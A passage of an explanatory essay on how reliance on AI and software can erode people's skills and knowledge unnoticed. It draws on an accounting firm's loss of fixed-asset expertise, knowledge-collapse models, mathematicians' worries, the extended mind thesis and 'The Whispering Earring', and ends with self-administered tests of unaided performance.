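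In 2015, managers replaced FAMSyst with a general accounting system so that the whole company would use the same software. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, and the managers didn't realise how much the accountants depended on the old one. The accountant who had taught the others disliked the decision and soon left. Those who remained had to do the work in Excel.

Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had entered the differences between the two kinds of depreciation. FAMSyst had always entered them automatically, and Amy said the accountants "kind of didn't even know" that it did, or that somebody had to. AccComp called in consultants from the program's makers, who traced the missing amounts and corrected the reports.

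The accountants seem to have known all along that they had stopped following the calculations. Sue, who had worked at the firm for 15 years, said there had been no danger "because [FAMSyst] worked". But the accountants did not know what they would be unable to do without FAMSyst. The missing entries never crossed their minds, so they had not misjudged their ability to calculate them. This is unawareness in the economists' strict sense, like that of the man who never thought about a rule on driveways.

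The managers knew even less. Carol, who ran the unit and was good at this kind of accounting, was surprised when an accountant could only tell her that some figures came "from the [FAMSyst] report". John, the team leader, had a good understanding of the work before the program arrived, but he said nobody recognised the risk while the program was running.

Sue had learned the work and then forgotten much of it. Amy and Mary had joined at about the time FAMSyst arrived and never learned the finer points. All three could produce equally good reports with FAMSyst, so the firm could not have told from their output who had lost a skill and who had never fully learned it.

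AccComp did recover. The accountants studied old client records, the program's manual and the tax law, and tried to work out from FAMSyst's Excel forms how it had calculated its figures. Managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues based all this on 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had lost skills themselves. Nobody tested the accountants, who were recalling attitudes from years earlier. People who have just made an embarrassing mistake may exaggerate how carefree they used to be. The missing entries, the consultants and the retraining are harder to misremember. The case is therefore good evidence that the firm could no longer do the work, but weaker evidence about why nobody foresaw this.

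### How the loss fed itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain what happened with four feedback loops.

| Loop | How it works |
|---|---|
| Mindfulness | The work is hard, so people concentrate on it. They become more skilled, and after a delay the work gets easier. |
| Reliance | The work is hard, so people give it to the software. It gets easier at once. |
| Individual skill erosion | People who rely on the software become complacent and pay less attention. They lose skill, so the work would be harder to do by hand, and they rely on the software more. |
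| Organisational skill erosion | Relying on the software improves the firm's results. Managers become complacent and stop insisting on training, so staff pay less attention, lose skill and rely on the software more. |

Careful work and software both made the accountants' job easier, but the software did so immediately. The organisational loop explains why managers didn't step in. Training takes time, which is hard to justify for a skill that nobody seems to need.

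The program's explanations may even have made things worse. According to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, the accountants felt safe relying on FAMSyst partly because they could look up its reasoning, though they rarely did. An AI system that offers to explain its answers could have the same effect.

The researchers worked out these loops from the interviews, then asked professional accountants whether the loops were understandable and useful. The accountants said they were, which makes the explanation more plausible but does not show that each step causes the next.

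### When beginners no longer do the beginners' work

AccComp found out within months because it took the software away. If a firm gives AI the tasks beginners used to learn from, the gap in knowledge may take much longer to appear.

Suppose an engineering firm hires two beginners a year. Each takes ten years to become an expert and then works for another twenty, so the firm always has 40 experts. This year it starts giving the beginners' work to AI, and new recruits no longer become experts. If the beginners it has already hired finish their training, the firm will have 40 experts for another ten years. It will then lose two a year, leaving 20 experts twenty years from now. By then, the managers who made the decision will probably have moved on, and the younger staff will never have seen anyone work differently.

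Besides technical skills, beginners miss knowledge that their company never wrote down. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who design computer chips or teach the subject, write in *Academia x Industry* that much of a chip company's knowledge exists only in its engineers' minds. For example, an engineer may remember why a design is allowed to break a timing rule. Other engineers used to pick up some of this knowledge in code reviews, mentoring and debugging sessions, so it disappeared only gradually when somebody left. Lee and colleagues think that AI will make the loss more abrupt, because it can't use what nobody wrote down.

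*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes Ide's (2025) model of a related problem. In the model, firms that automate entry-level tasks can slow long-term growth, because novices no longer learn tacit knowledge by working with experts.

So far the case for a loss across generations rests on models and on practitioners' experience. ChatGPT is only four years old, so nobody has yet been able to follow people who began their careers using it into senior roles.

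### Software that nobody can explain

Programmers already let AI write a great deal of their code, so software teams may be among the first to lose knowledge in this way. The computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) calls it cognitive debt when a team works so fast that its members no longer understand their own program. This differs from technical debt, the older term for shortcuts that make code harder to change later. AI could write tidy code and still leave a team with cognitive debt.

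Storey builds on the computer scientist Peter Naur's idea that a program is both its code and a theory in the developers' minds of what the program does, how it carries out their intentions and how they can change it. In a large project, each developer has only part of this theory.

Storey saw a team lose its theory in a course she taught, in which students built software products over a semester. By week seven or eight, one team could not make even simple changes without breaking something. The students knew something was wrong but mistakenly blamed messy code. When Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

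This is one team, and Storey does not say how much of its code AI had written. In *Cognitive debt*, she reports that developers later told her they had the same problem. Lee and colleagues have seen chip designers who sometimes couldn't explain why an AI's solution worked. These reports come from people who know the work well, but none of them counted how often such problems occur.

The evidence on individuals is firmer. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who used AI learned less about a new library. But they worked alone for half an hour, and a team might do better if its members understand different parts of the program, or worse if everyone assumes that someone else understands them.

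In Becker and colleagues' trial of early-2025 AI tools, developers worked on large projects they knew well, and Rohde reports that they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The AI lacked important undocumented knowledge of the projects and missed, for instance, that new code had to stay compatible with older versions. The developers could catch such mistakes because they already had a theory of the program. Newer tools make fewer of these mistakes, but a team that has lost the theory is less able to catch those that remain.

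Teams can sometimes sense the loss. Storey lists warning signs such as developers hesitating to change a system for fear of breaking it, or a growing feeling that the system is a black box. She has also suggested that AI, if people use it deliberately, could help make the thinking behind a program more visible.

### Mathematicians on solving without understanding

Leading mathematicians have said openly that they fear such a loss. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. He had signed it with 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. A week later it had over 7,000 signatures, according to *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

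The declaration accepts that AI can now solve major open problems, but argues that a solution is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want. When a person solved a famous problem, it was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying, ideally until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies can now produce solutions much faster than mathematicians can do this work. The signatories fear that the "human transmission chain" will break if nobody does it for the AI's ideas. They also say that they often give students a problem mainly to develop the students' skills, which doesn't happen when a student gets the solution from AI.

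In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues that publishing a solution isn't enough, because people can't understand anything deeply just by reading it and have to reconstruct it for themselves. His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Even if the proof is valid, Cohn says, it has had less impact than one would hope because other mathematicians haven't been able to fully understand it. He finds that AI solutions are often messy and full of needless calculation. Mathematicians also have little incentive to tidy them up, since they get less credit for tidying up a discovery than for making one.

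Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the building blocks of a large class of algebraic structures. Its proof took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in a similar way. He is right that no individual needs to understand everything, but the people who wrote the classification proof presumably understood their own parts, while an AI can produce a proof that nobody has understood even in part.

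Mathematicians can notice this more easily than AccComp's accountants could, because they can list the AI proofs that nobody has digested. They will find it harder to identify the methods and questions they would have come across by working on the problems themselves. The declaration does not measure lost understanding. Its authority comes from the signatories' long experience of how mathematicians learn from one another, though they also have a stake in how the profession values their work.

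Some students may already be trying less. Gireeja Ranade's *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (2026) quotes a once-motivated student who now says, "I don't feel like putting in any effort at all". This is only one student, but an economic model shows that the number who react this way could matter a great deal.

### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues asked whether a whole society's knowledge could shrink because of AI. Their model rests on four main assumptions:

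1. A good decision takes both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case, and each makes the other more useful.
2. People acquire both kinds through the same effort.
3. General knowledge spreads through the community, but people ignore this benefit to others when they decide how much effort to make.
4. AI gives advice on the particular case, so people have less reason to make the effort.

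*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis. She finds out what is wrong with her patient and adds a little to medical knowledge. If AI makes the diagnosis, the patient may do better, but nobody learns the general lesson. As general knowledge declines, effort becomes less rewarding, so people put in even less.

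Kallel and El Louadi reduce this to one equation. If G is the stock of general knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is people's average effort, then next year's stock is

G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe,

where δ is the share of knowledge that is lost each year and λ is how much effort adds.

An example with invented numbers shows how knowledge can collapse. Let δ and λ both be 0.1. Suppose people make an effort of 0.8 when there is enough general knowledge (G) to make it worthwhile, and no effort otherwise. While they make the effort, G settles at 0.8, where the 0.08 lost each year equals the 0.08 added. Better AI makes effort less useful, so G must be higher before people will make the effort. The table shows where G ends up.

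| | Effort worthwhile if G is above | G starts at 0.8 | G starts at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fairly accurate AI | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Very accurate AI | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

With fairly accurate AI, a society that starts with plenty of knowledge keeps it, but one that starts with less, or suffers a setback, loses everything. With very accurate AI, knowledge collapses from any starting point in the table, halving in about seven years. Real people would reduce their effort more gradually, but Acemoglu and colleagues prove that their full model can also behave in these ways.

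The paper concludes that society could be better off with less accurate AI. The MIT Stone Center, which published it, describes a policy of pausing agentic AI until public knowledge recovers and then permanently capping the AI's accuracy.

In the model, people correctly judge how good the AI is and choose what is best for themselves, but knowledge still collapses because most of the benefit of their effort goes to others. The model describes how knowledge could be lost, but gives no reason to think the loss would be hidden. A society could see its knowledge shrinking, as fishermen can see a shared stock of fish declining.

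#### Objections and evidence

Knowledge collapses only if people cut their effort sharply when AI improves. Kallel and El Louadi point out that Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate how large the cut is. Curiosity or professional duty might keep many people working. Kallel and El Louadi also criticise the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge, which looks doubtful now that AI solves major problems in mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider a version in which AI generates some knowledge by itself. In that version, knowledge can still collapse, but some of it survives.

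In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations don't overlap and argues that its stability results would change if they did. Older people teaching younger ones would probably slow a collapse, though this helps less if the young see no reason to learn.

The most relevant data come from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), who found that activity fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the model, since a programmer who asks a chatbot leaves no answer for others to find. But the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, so the fall doesn't show that programmers as a whole knew less.

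Other researchers expect different kinds of damage. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) describes people learning from an online archive to which both humans and AI contribute. If the archive gets worse, people may learn less from it and make worse contributions. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) cites Peterson (2024) as arguing that reliance on AI narrows public knowledge. A narrowing might be harder to notice than a general decline because people would still know plenty about the subjects that remained. Scientists can suffer from the illusion of exploratory breadth for the same reason.

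### What records, tests and proofs preserve

One reply to these worries is that people can write down what they know. Lee and colleagues want chip companies to record their specifications, constraints and unstated assumptions in a form AI can read, so that the knowledge remains when an engineer leaves. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, better sharing of what people have learned always makes society better off.

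AccComp's recovery supports this reply, since its accountants relearned their work partly from old records. The makers of FAMSyst had also kept the expertise, so only AccComp had lost it. However, the program's explanations had been available for the seven years in which the accountants' skills faded. The accountants had little reason to read about a task they thought was taken care of.

Software tests preserve more specific knowledge. A test is a short program that checks whether another program gives the right result in a particular case. If a developer deletes an odd-looking line and a test fails, she learns that the line matters. She may not learn why, so she can't judge whether the reason still applies. An automatic check for missing depreciation entries would have caught AccComp's mistake before its clients did. But whoever wrote the check would have had to know that the entries were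 needed, and the check would not have taught anyone how to calculate them.

A machine-checked proof is a more complete record, because a computer has verified every step. Mathematicians can rely on the theorem even if nobody remembers how the proof works. But if Cohn is right about how people come to understand mathematics, storing the proof does not preserve anyone's understanding of why it works, where else its ideas might be useful or what to ask next. A mathematician could recover some of this by working through the proof, perhaps with an AI to explain it. Cohn hopes this is easier than solving the problem from scratch, but warns that it can still be slow and very unpleasant.

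## Is it a loss if the AI is always available?

AccComp's accountants got into trouble because their managers took FAMSyst away. If the firm had kept it, clients would still have received correct reports, and it would hardly have mattered that nobody could produce them by hand. Most people today couldn't light a fire without matches or a lighter, and few of them mind. If someone will have AI for the rest of her life, losing a skill that it can replace may be no worse than that.

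### Plato's complaint about writing

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invents letters and promises King Thamus that they will improve people's memories. Thamus thinks writing will weaken memory instead, because people will rely on it and stop practising. He also thinks they will read a great deal without being taught, so they will "seem to know many things, when they are for the most part ignorant". He doesn't quite say whether they will fool themselves as well as others.

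Socrates adds that a text can't answer questions, because a reader who asks what it means only gets the same words again. But he allows that writing can remind people of what they already know.

The usual reply to Thamus is that writing gave us science, law and history, and that we know about his complaint only because Plato wrote it down. This is a good argument that writing was worthwhile, but it doesn't show that nothing was lost. Thamus was probably right that people would memorise less.

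The retort is also little help in judging whether AI's benefits will outweigh its drawbacks. Writing spared people from memorizing words, but readers still had to follow an argument and decide whether it was any good, and AI can do much of that for them. However, Socrates's complaint that written words can't answer questions doesn't apply to a chatbot, which can answer questions about what it has written.

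The retort does show that losing a skill isn't bad in itself. People who learn that ancient poets could recite for hours may be impressed, but they rarely feel deprived of that skill.

### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) make the bolder claim that a tool can be part of a person's mind. One of their examples is the game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player needs about a second to rotate a shape in her head, but only about 0.3 seconds to choose a button and rotate it on the screen. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit, so the rotation on the screen does the same job as the one in the head. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it that when it happens outside.

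They then apply this to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because he uses his notebook as she uses her memory.

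Clark and Chalmers point to three features of Otto's case that make it plausible to count the information in his notebook among his beliefs. He always has the notebook and rarely acts without consulting it, he can find things in it easily, and he automatically trusts what he finds. He also consciously accepted each piece of information in the past and wrote it down for that reason, but they are less sure that a belief requires this fourth feature.

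If an AI can be part of someone's mind in this way, experiments that take it away are harder to interpret. Clark and Chalmers write that a person's competence drops when the external part is removed, "just as it would if we removed part of its brain". If Inga couldn't recall the address with part of her brain switched off, that wouldn't show that she had never known it.

People who treat the internet's knowledge as their own may not always be wrong. Someone holding a phone who says "I know how to get there" may be right for practical purposes. But Ward's participants were predicting how well they would do without Google, so they were wrong even if we count the internet as part of the mind.

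Clark has since applied the idea to generative AI. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* quotes him as writing in 2025 that the brain "is unconcerned about where and how things get done". The article's example is Google Maps. A traveller will arrive whether her directions come from her brain or her phone, as long as they are always available and rarely wrong.

### Is a chatbot like the notebook?

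In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of their conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Many people now fit that description.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | A chatbot on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Always there, and consulted before acting | Yes | For heavy users, mostly |
| Easy to use | Yes | Yes |
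| Trusted automatically | Yes | By many people, much of the time |
| Contents accepted in the past | Yes | Usually not |

Clark and Chalmers say that the contents of a personal organiser count less clearly as its owner's beliefs if he often answers "I don't know" instead of checking it. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people said "I don't know" far less often when they could ask an AI. By this test, the AI's answers came close to counting as their own beliefs, although nearly everything it told them about the films was false.

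So an AI could meet the conditions without giving anyone knowledge. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who has mistakenly written down that the museum is on 51st Street. They say he believes it, and he walks to the wrong place.

The fourth condition causes more difficulty. When the councillor asks about traffic on side streets, the AI composes an answer that she has never seen. If she believed that answer all along just because she would have accepted it, then she also already believes whatever the AI would tell her about Norwegian tax law, which is absurd. She might even get two different answers if she asked twice. Notes that she wrote herself and saved with the AI are much more like Otto's notebook.

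Otto also does his own reasoning. He looks up a street and then works out what to do. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that even when thinking extends beyond the body, the person "remains the core and currently the most active element", which it calls organism-centred cognition. A person who pastes a logic problem into ChatGPT and copies out the answer is not the most active element in solving it.

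People can accept the extended mind thesis and still worry about AI. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, start from extended cognition and argue that generative AI risks making students less mentally active. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, want designers to treat AI as a component of the user's own thinking, but they still count deskilling among the risks, which they blame on handing work over without deciding who should do what.

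The extended mind thesis also makes some losses look worse. Otto's notebook changes only when he writes in it, while a company can alter or withdraw an AI overnight. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If an AI is part of its user's mind, shutting it down is closer to injuring her than to discontinuing a product.

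### Trusting an expert one can't check

Someone who finds the extended mind far-fetched can still defend relying on AI. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that it is often rational to believe experts without being able to check what they say.

Suppose a doctor has good evidence that a drug is safe, and her patient has good reason to think she has it. Hardwig's argument implies that the patient then has good reason to believe the drug is safe, even if he has never seen the evidence and couldn't follow it. If he insisted on working it out for himself, he would probably do worse, so thinking for himself would be less rational.

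Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. If knowing a result required having all the evidence for it, none of them would know the result of their own paper. He concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, or the group knows them and no individual does.

Hardwig's argument seems to apply quite well to AI. A patient may even have better grounds for trusting an AI than a doctor, because researchers can test a model on thousands of cases and publish its error rate, which they rarely do for a doctor.

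But a heart surgeon will usually admit that she knows nothing about tax law, whereas a chatbot may answer questions about heart surgery and tax law in the same assured tone. People are also used to judging other people. Gutoreva and colleagues cite research on epistemic vigilance, people's alertness to whether a speaker is competent, has something to gain or might be lying. Some signs people look for, such as a clear and confident explanation, are less useful with a system that explains everything that way.

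A patient who trusts a model because doctors have tested it is relying on those doctors' ability to tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one. If doctors gradually lose that skill, he will have less reason to trust the next model, and he probably won't know it. Testing models against known outcomes helps, since a biopsy can confirm a cancer whatever the doctor thinks. It helps less with questions such as whether a treatment plan was sensible.

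Hardwig's patient also knows that he is relying on his doctor. If he learns that she has lost her licence, he can reconsider what she told him. A councillor who has come to think that the AI's argument was her own can't do the same when she hears that the AI gets traffic statistics wrong. Hardwig's defence of depending on others is good, but it works much less well for people who don't realise they are doing it.

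### Knowing an answer and understanding it

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a child whose house has burned down. His father tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. The child now knows why the house burned down, but he doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. He couldn't say, for example, whether unplugging the toaster would have helped.

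The councillor may be in a similar position. She knows from her briefing that lower speed limits reduce accidents. If she also understood why, she could work out what to expect on a street that already has speed bumps, or notice when a colleague draws the wrong conclusion from the same figures. Socrates had something like this in mind when he contrasted writing with knowledge that a learner can defend.

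An AI that is always available makes this difference less important. The councillor can ask it about speed bumps and have it find the flaw in her colleague's argument. With enough questions, she could do nearly everything that someone who understood the subject could, only more slowly.

The councillor still has to think of the questions. Otto knows that he needs an address before he opens his notebook, but she won't ask about side streets if they never occur to her, even if the AI is always available. A better AI might raise the matter unprompted, which would make this objection much weaker. She would still find it hard to judge which of its suggestions deserved attention, because that takes some understanding of traffic.

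#### Understanding for its own sake

People also value understanding when they have no practical use for it. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, and people still study the game. A 2022 study described in Transformer found that after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion, professional Go players started making better moves, including some that nobody had seen before. One former champion said AlphaGo had made him realise he had to study more.

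In the opinion piece *The AI extended student mind*, a university teacher describes philosophy students who called ChatGPT a useful extension of their minds, applying an idea of Clark and Chalmers's from the course. Some prospective students complained that teachers who ban ChatGPT make a hard process needlessly harder. The teacher replies that some deliberate inefficiency is part of what makes education meaningful.

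The students have a point if the difficulty teaches them nothing. But someone who wants to learn to think through a philosophical problem won't learn sooner by having ChatGPT do it for her, just as she wouldn't get fit by sending someone else to the gym. This argument only works for people who want the ability, so a student who wants only the degree could reasonably be unpersuaded.

### When the AI is better than the expert

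Macnamara and colleagues, who warned that surgeons might lose skills without noticing, accept that people may no longer need a skill if AI becomes nearly perfect at the task in nearly all circumstances. They make exceptions for fields where new problems keep appearing, and for times when the AI is biased, offline or making errors. They expect medicine to keep needing human experts because of new viruses, unusual injuries and differences between patients.

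AI has solved major open problems in mathematics since 2024, when they argued that people would have to solve the really new problems because AI has to learn from existing data. That part of their argument already looks dated. A new virus is different because somebody has to collect data about it first, but human experts have to wait for those data too.

Even when an AI does better than experts, an expert can help catch its mistakes. Suppose an AI judges whether each of 1,000 patients has a certain disease, and it is wrong about 10 of them. A doctor working alone would be wrong about 100, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The two will disagree about 108 patients, and the AI will be right about 99 of those, so overruling it would usually be a mistake. But if the hospital orders a further, reliable test whenever they disagree, it will catch nine of the AI's ten mistakes.

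The table shows what happens if the doctor loses some of her skill, or if the AI improves.

| | Patients needing a further test | AI mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong about 10, doctor about 100 | 108 | 9 of 10 |
| AI wrong about 10, doctor about 300 | 304 | 7 of 10 |
| AI wrong about 10, doctor copies the AI | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| AI wrong about 1, doctor about 100 | About 101 | 0.9 of 1, on average |

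A doctor's skill can therefore be worth keeping even when the AI makes a tenth as many mistakes. She has to judge each patient before she sees the AI's answer, or she may just follow it, as many of Shaw and Nave's participants did. The last row supports Macnamara and colleagues' concession. Once the AI is wrong about only one patient in 1,000, the hospital needs about 100 further tests to find that patient, and the money might do more good elsewhere. A second AI could also do the checking if it didn't make the same mistakes as the first.

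An accurate AI can also disappear, as FAMSyst did. People could lose an AI because the price goes up, the provider goes bankrupt or a new employer forbids it. This alone isn't a reason to keep every skill, just as the risk of a car breaking down isn't a reason to keep a horse. Whether a skill is worth keeping depends on how much harm would occur before the person found a substitute or relearned the work. AccComp's accountants needed about two years. A firm can survive a delay that long, but a patient could die if a surgeon lost her AI during an operation and couldn't continue without it.

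Cash and colleagues point out that people who rely on AI may also get better at working with it as they practise. A doctor who has become worse at reading scans but very good at recognising which ones an AI can't read reliably might be more useful than before. But it isn't clear that she could keep recognising them for long without being good at reading scans herself.

### An adviser that is always right

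All these objections depend on the AI making a mistake, being unavailable or replacing something the person wanted to do herself. A short story known as "The Whispering Earring" (Scott Alexander, *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, 2012) removes the first two conditions. It is about a magical earring that gives its wearer advice. The earring's first advice is always "Better for you if you take me off." If she ignores this, the earring never repeats it.

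After that, the earring tells her what will make her happiest, and it is always right. At first it advises her only on major decisions, but later it tells her what to have for breakfast, and eventually which muscles to move. She follows it without thinking. Wearers usually end up rich, loved and surrounded by a large family, and none of the 274 recorded wearers regretted taking its advice. But when priests prepared their bodies for burial, they found that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in thinking, had wasted away.

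The absence of regret is weaker evidence than it looks, because people regret a choice by comparing it with what else they might have done. A wearer whose neocortex has wasted away can't make that comparison. The earring's advice also only has to be "better than what the wearer would have come up with on her own", a standard that gets easier to meet as she gets worse at deciding. One reader asked in the comments whether the wearer would have grown wiser without the earring. That question is about counterfactual ability (C) over a whole life, and the story doesn't say how good her life would have been if she had made her own mistakes and learned from them.

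Suppose, though, that her life is better than it would have been. Another reader commented that she then wouldn't care who was living it. Scott Alexander asked in reply whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that ate her brain, took over her goals and lived a similar but better life.

*Contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring*, a 2026 essay, defends the earring by arguing that if a wearer's goals, relationships and character all continue, it shouldn't matter whether her brain or the earring does the work. The author takes stimulants for ADHD and says they help him do what he already wanted to do without making him someone else. People also delegate constantly within their own bodies, since nobody consciously controls each muscle when pronouncing a word.

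Several readers objected that the earring makes different, better decisions than the wearer would, rather than making the same decisions more efficiently. One wrote that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied the moves of the program Stockfish, he would "win more games" but "play less chess". Another was tempted to wear the earring for real-world tasks but not for video games.

That last reaction seems sensible. People want some things done, such as their tax returns, and want to do other things themselves. An earring that took over the tax returns would be welcome, but if it took over the things the wearer wanted to do herself, she would lose something even if every result improved, because she wanted to do the work as well as have the result.

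#### Does it matter that she doesn't notice?

Suppose two women wear the earring and live equally happy and successful lives. The first understood beforehand that she would lose the ability to decide for herself and accepted this. The second was never warned and never finds out. Both lost the same ability and gained the same benefits, so any difference between them must come from what they knew.

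If the second woman would have refused had she known, she seems to have been wronged, although she will never feel it. She had a preference about what kind of life to lead, and she didn't get to act on it. If she would have agreed, the missing warning did her little harm. Some people will reject even the first judgement, because they think nothing can be bad for a person unless it affects her experience. For everyone else, how bad an unnoticed loss is depends partly on whether the person would have agreed to it. Most people would probably agree to forget long division, but fewer would agree to lose the ability to tell whether an argument is any good.

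*Contra* compares the earring's warning to informed consent. The consent is poor because the wearer hears the warning only once, before she knows what the loss will be like, and she becomes less able to reconsider over time. Losing most skills doesn't prevent a person from reconsidering. Someone who forgets long division can still decide she wants it back, but someone who has lost the ability to weigh her own choices may never think to ask for it.

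*Sadly the whispering earring*, another 2026 post, describes a milder version of the trade in real life. Its writer had spent a couple of months using Anthropic's model Claude as a diary that replies. He was finishing tasks he had put off for years and easily keeping habits he had often failed to form. He was willing to ask Claude's opinion about job offers but not to let it choose, and he thought having it write such a post for him would be "very wrong".

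He wondered whether using Claude was helping him learn to organise his life without it, or whether his ability to do so was weakening from disuse. He couldn't tell from his recent productivity, which might not even have been due to Claude, since he usually has a burst of energy in March and burns out in the middle of May.

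## How can a hidden loss be found and reduced?

The man with the Claude diary could try a withdrawal test, which means taking the AI away and measuring what the person can still do. He would give up the diary for two weeks and count the tasks he finishes. That count is U, his unaided performance. If he writes down beforehand how many tasks he expects to finish, he also has P, his estimate of U.

Suppose he expects to finish ten tasks and finishes six. He has overrated himself, but Claude may not be the reason, because he might have finished only six anyway, especially in mid-May. To know whether he has lost anything, he also needs C, the number he would have finished had he never used Claude. His own guess at C is Q. He can't test C directly, but he could estimate it from similar people who don't use AI, or from his own record from earlier Mays.

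### What each test measures

| | U | P | C | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a score, then work unaided | Yes | Yes | No | Only if asked |
| Explain a topic aloud before and after using AI | Roughly | As a rating | No | No |
| Write one's own answer or search plan first, then compare | Roughly | No | No | No |
| Hold a drill without the system | Yes | If staff predict the result | No | Only if asked |
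| Study an outage | Roughly | No | No | No |
| Add a comparison group | | | Yes | |
| Add an earlier record | | | Roughly, for a settled skill | |

The explanation test extends the procedure that Rozenblit and Keil used with zips. The councillor would rate her understanding before and after explaining aloud why lower speed limits reduce accidents. She would then read the AI's briefing, close it and explain the subject again. Any improvement would show what she learned from the briefing, but not what she would have learned from spending an evening searching.

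A search plan lists what she would look up if she had no AI, and she can compare it with the briefing. If she planned to check whether the studies covered streets like hers and the briefing doesn't mention this, she has found a gap. The comparison can't reveal a question that both omit, and both might well omit traffic on the neighbouring streets.

An earlier record is a poor guide to C for someone who is still learning. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people worked alone, then with AI available, then alone again. Those who never asked for AI improved substantially between the two solo rounds, so a first-round score would have underestimated C. In the last round, people who had used AI got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But people chose whether to use AI, so the difference may be because weaker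 solvers asked for more help.

Even for a settled skill, conditions may have changed since the earlier record. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published criticisms of the colonoscopy study, in which doctors working without AI found fewer adenomas after the tool was introduced than before. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Two other measures, including the number of adenomas found per examination, did not fall significantly, which would be unexpected if the doctors had lost skill.

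Several tests are better than two. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes switching the AI off at regular intervals and dividing the change in a person's unaided score, U, by the time between tests. If a translator scores 80 in January and 76 in March, she is losing two points a month. The paper tried this only on simulated people, but it also includes harder and unfamiliar tasks. This is a sensible precaution because real people get better at a test they take repeatedly, which could hide a loss.

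AI companies' records of conversations are little help in finding a hidden loss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these large datasets don't show what users can do unaided, and that the studies that measure this are small.

### A test to run over a month

The councillor could be her own comparison group by randomising topics instead of people. She would list twelve subjects she needs to know about, such as parking permits and school meals, and shuffle cards to pick six to research with AI. She would research the other six without it. She would cover four subjects a week for three weeks, stop whenever she normally would, and note how long each one took.

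A friend writes five questions on each subject without knowing which method she used. A week after studying a subject, she answers its questions without help. Before each test on an AI subject, she writes down how many she expects to get right and how many she thinks she would have got right after searching for herself. Her totals might look like this:

| | Out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Right on the subjects she researched herself (C) | 21 |
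| Right on the AI subjects (U) | 16 |
| Her prediction for the AI subjects (P) | 18 |
| Her guess at what she would have scored on them after searching (Q) | 19 |

She has lost 21 − 16 = 5 answers but thinks she has lost only 19 − 18 = 1, so she hasn't noticed 4 of them. If searching took 40 minutes a subject and the AI took 15, she has also saved two and a half hours. She may decide that the time saved was worth the lost answers for school meals, but not for the subject she has to vote on.

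The biggest weakness is that the result could be due to chance. Even if both methods taught her equally well, she would see a gap of five or more in either direction more than a fifth of the time, and more often if some subjects were harder than others. She would need to repeat the test for several months before trusting the result. Knowing a test is coming may also make her read the AI's answers more carefully than usual.

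The test also can't detect what she lost before it began. If years of using AI have made her worse at searching, her result of 21 is already lower than it would have been. And because the test measures what she learns about new subjects, it can't show whether an old skill has faded.

### Drills, planted errors and outages

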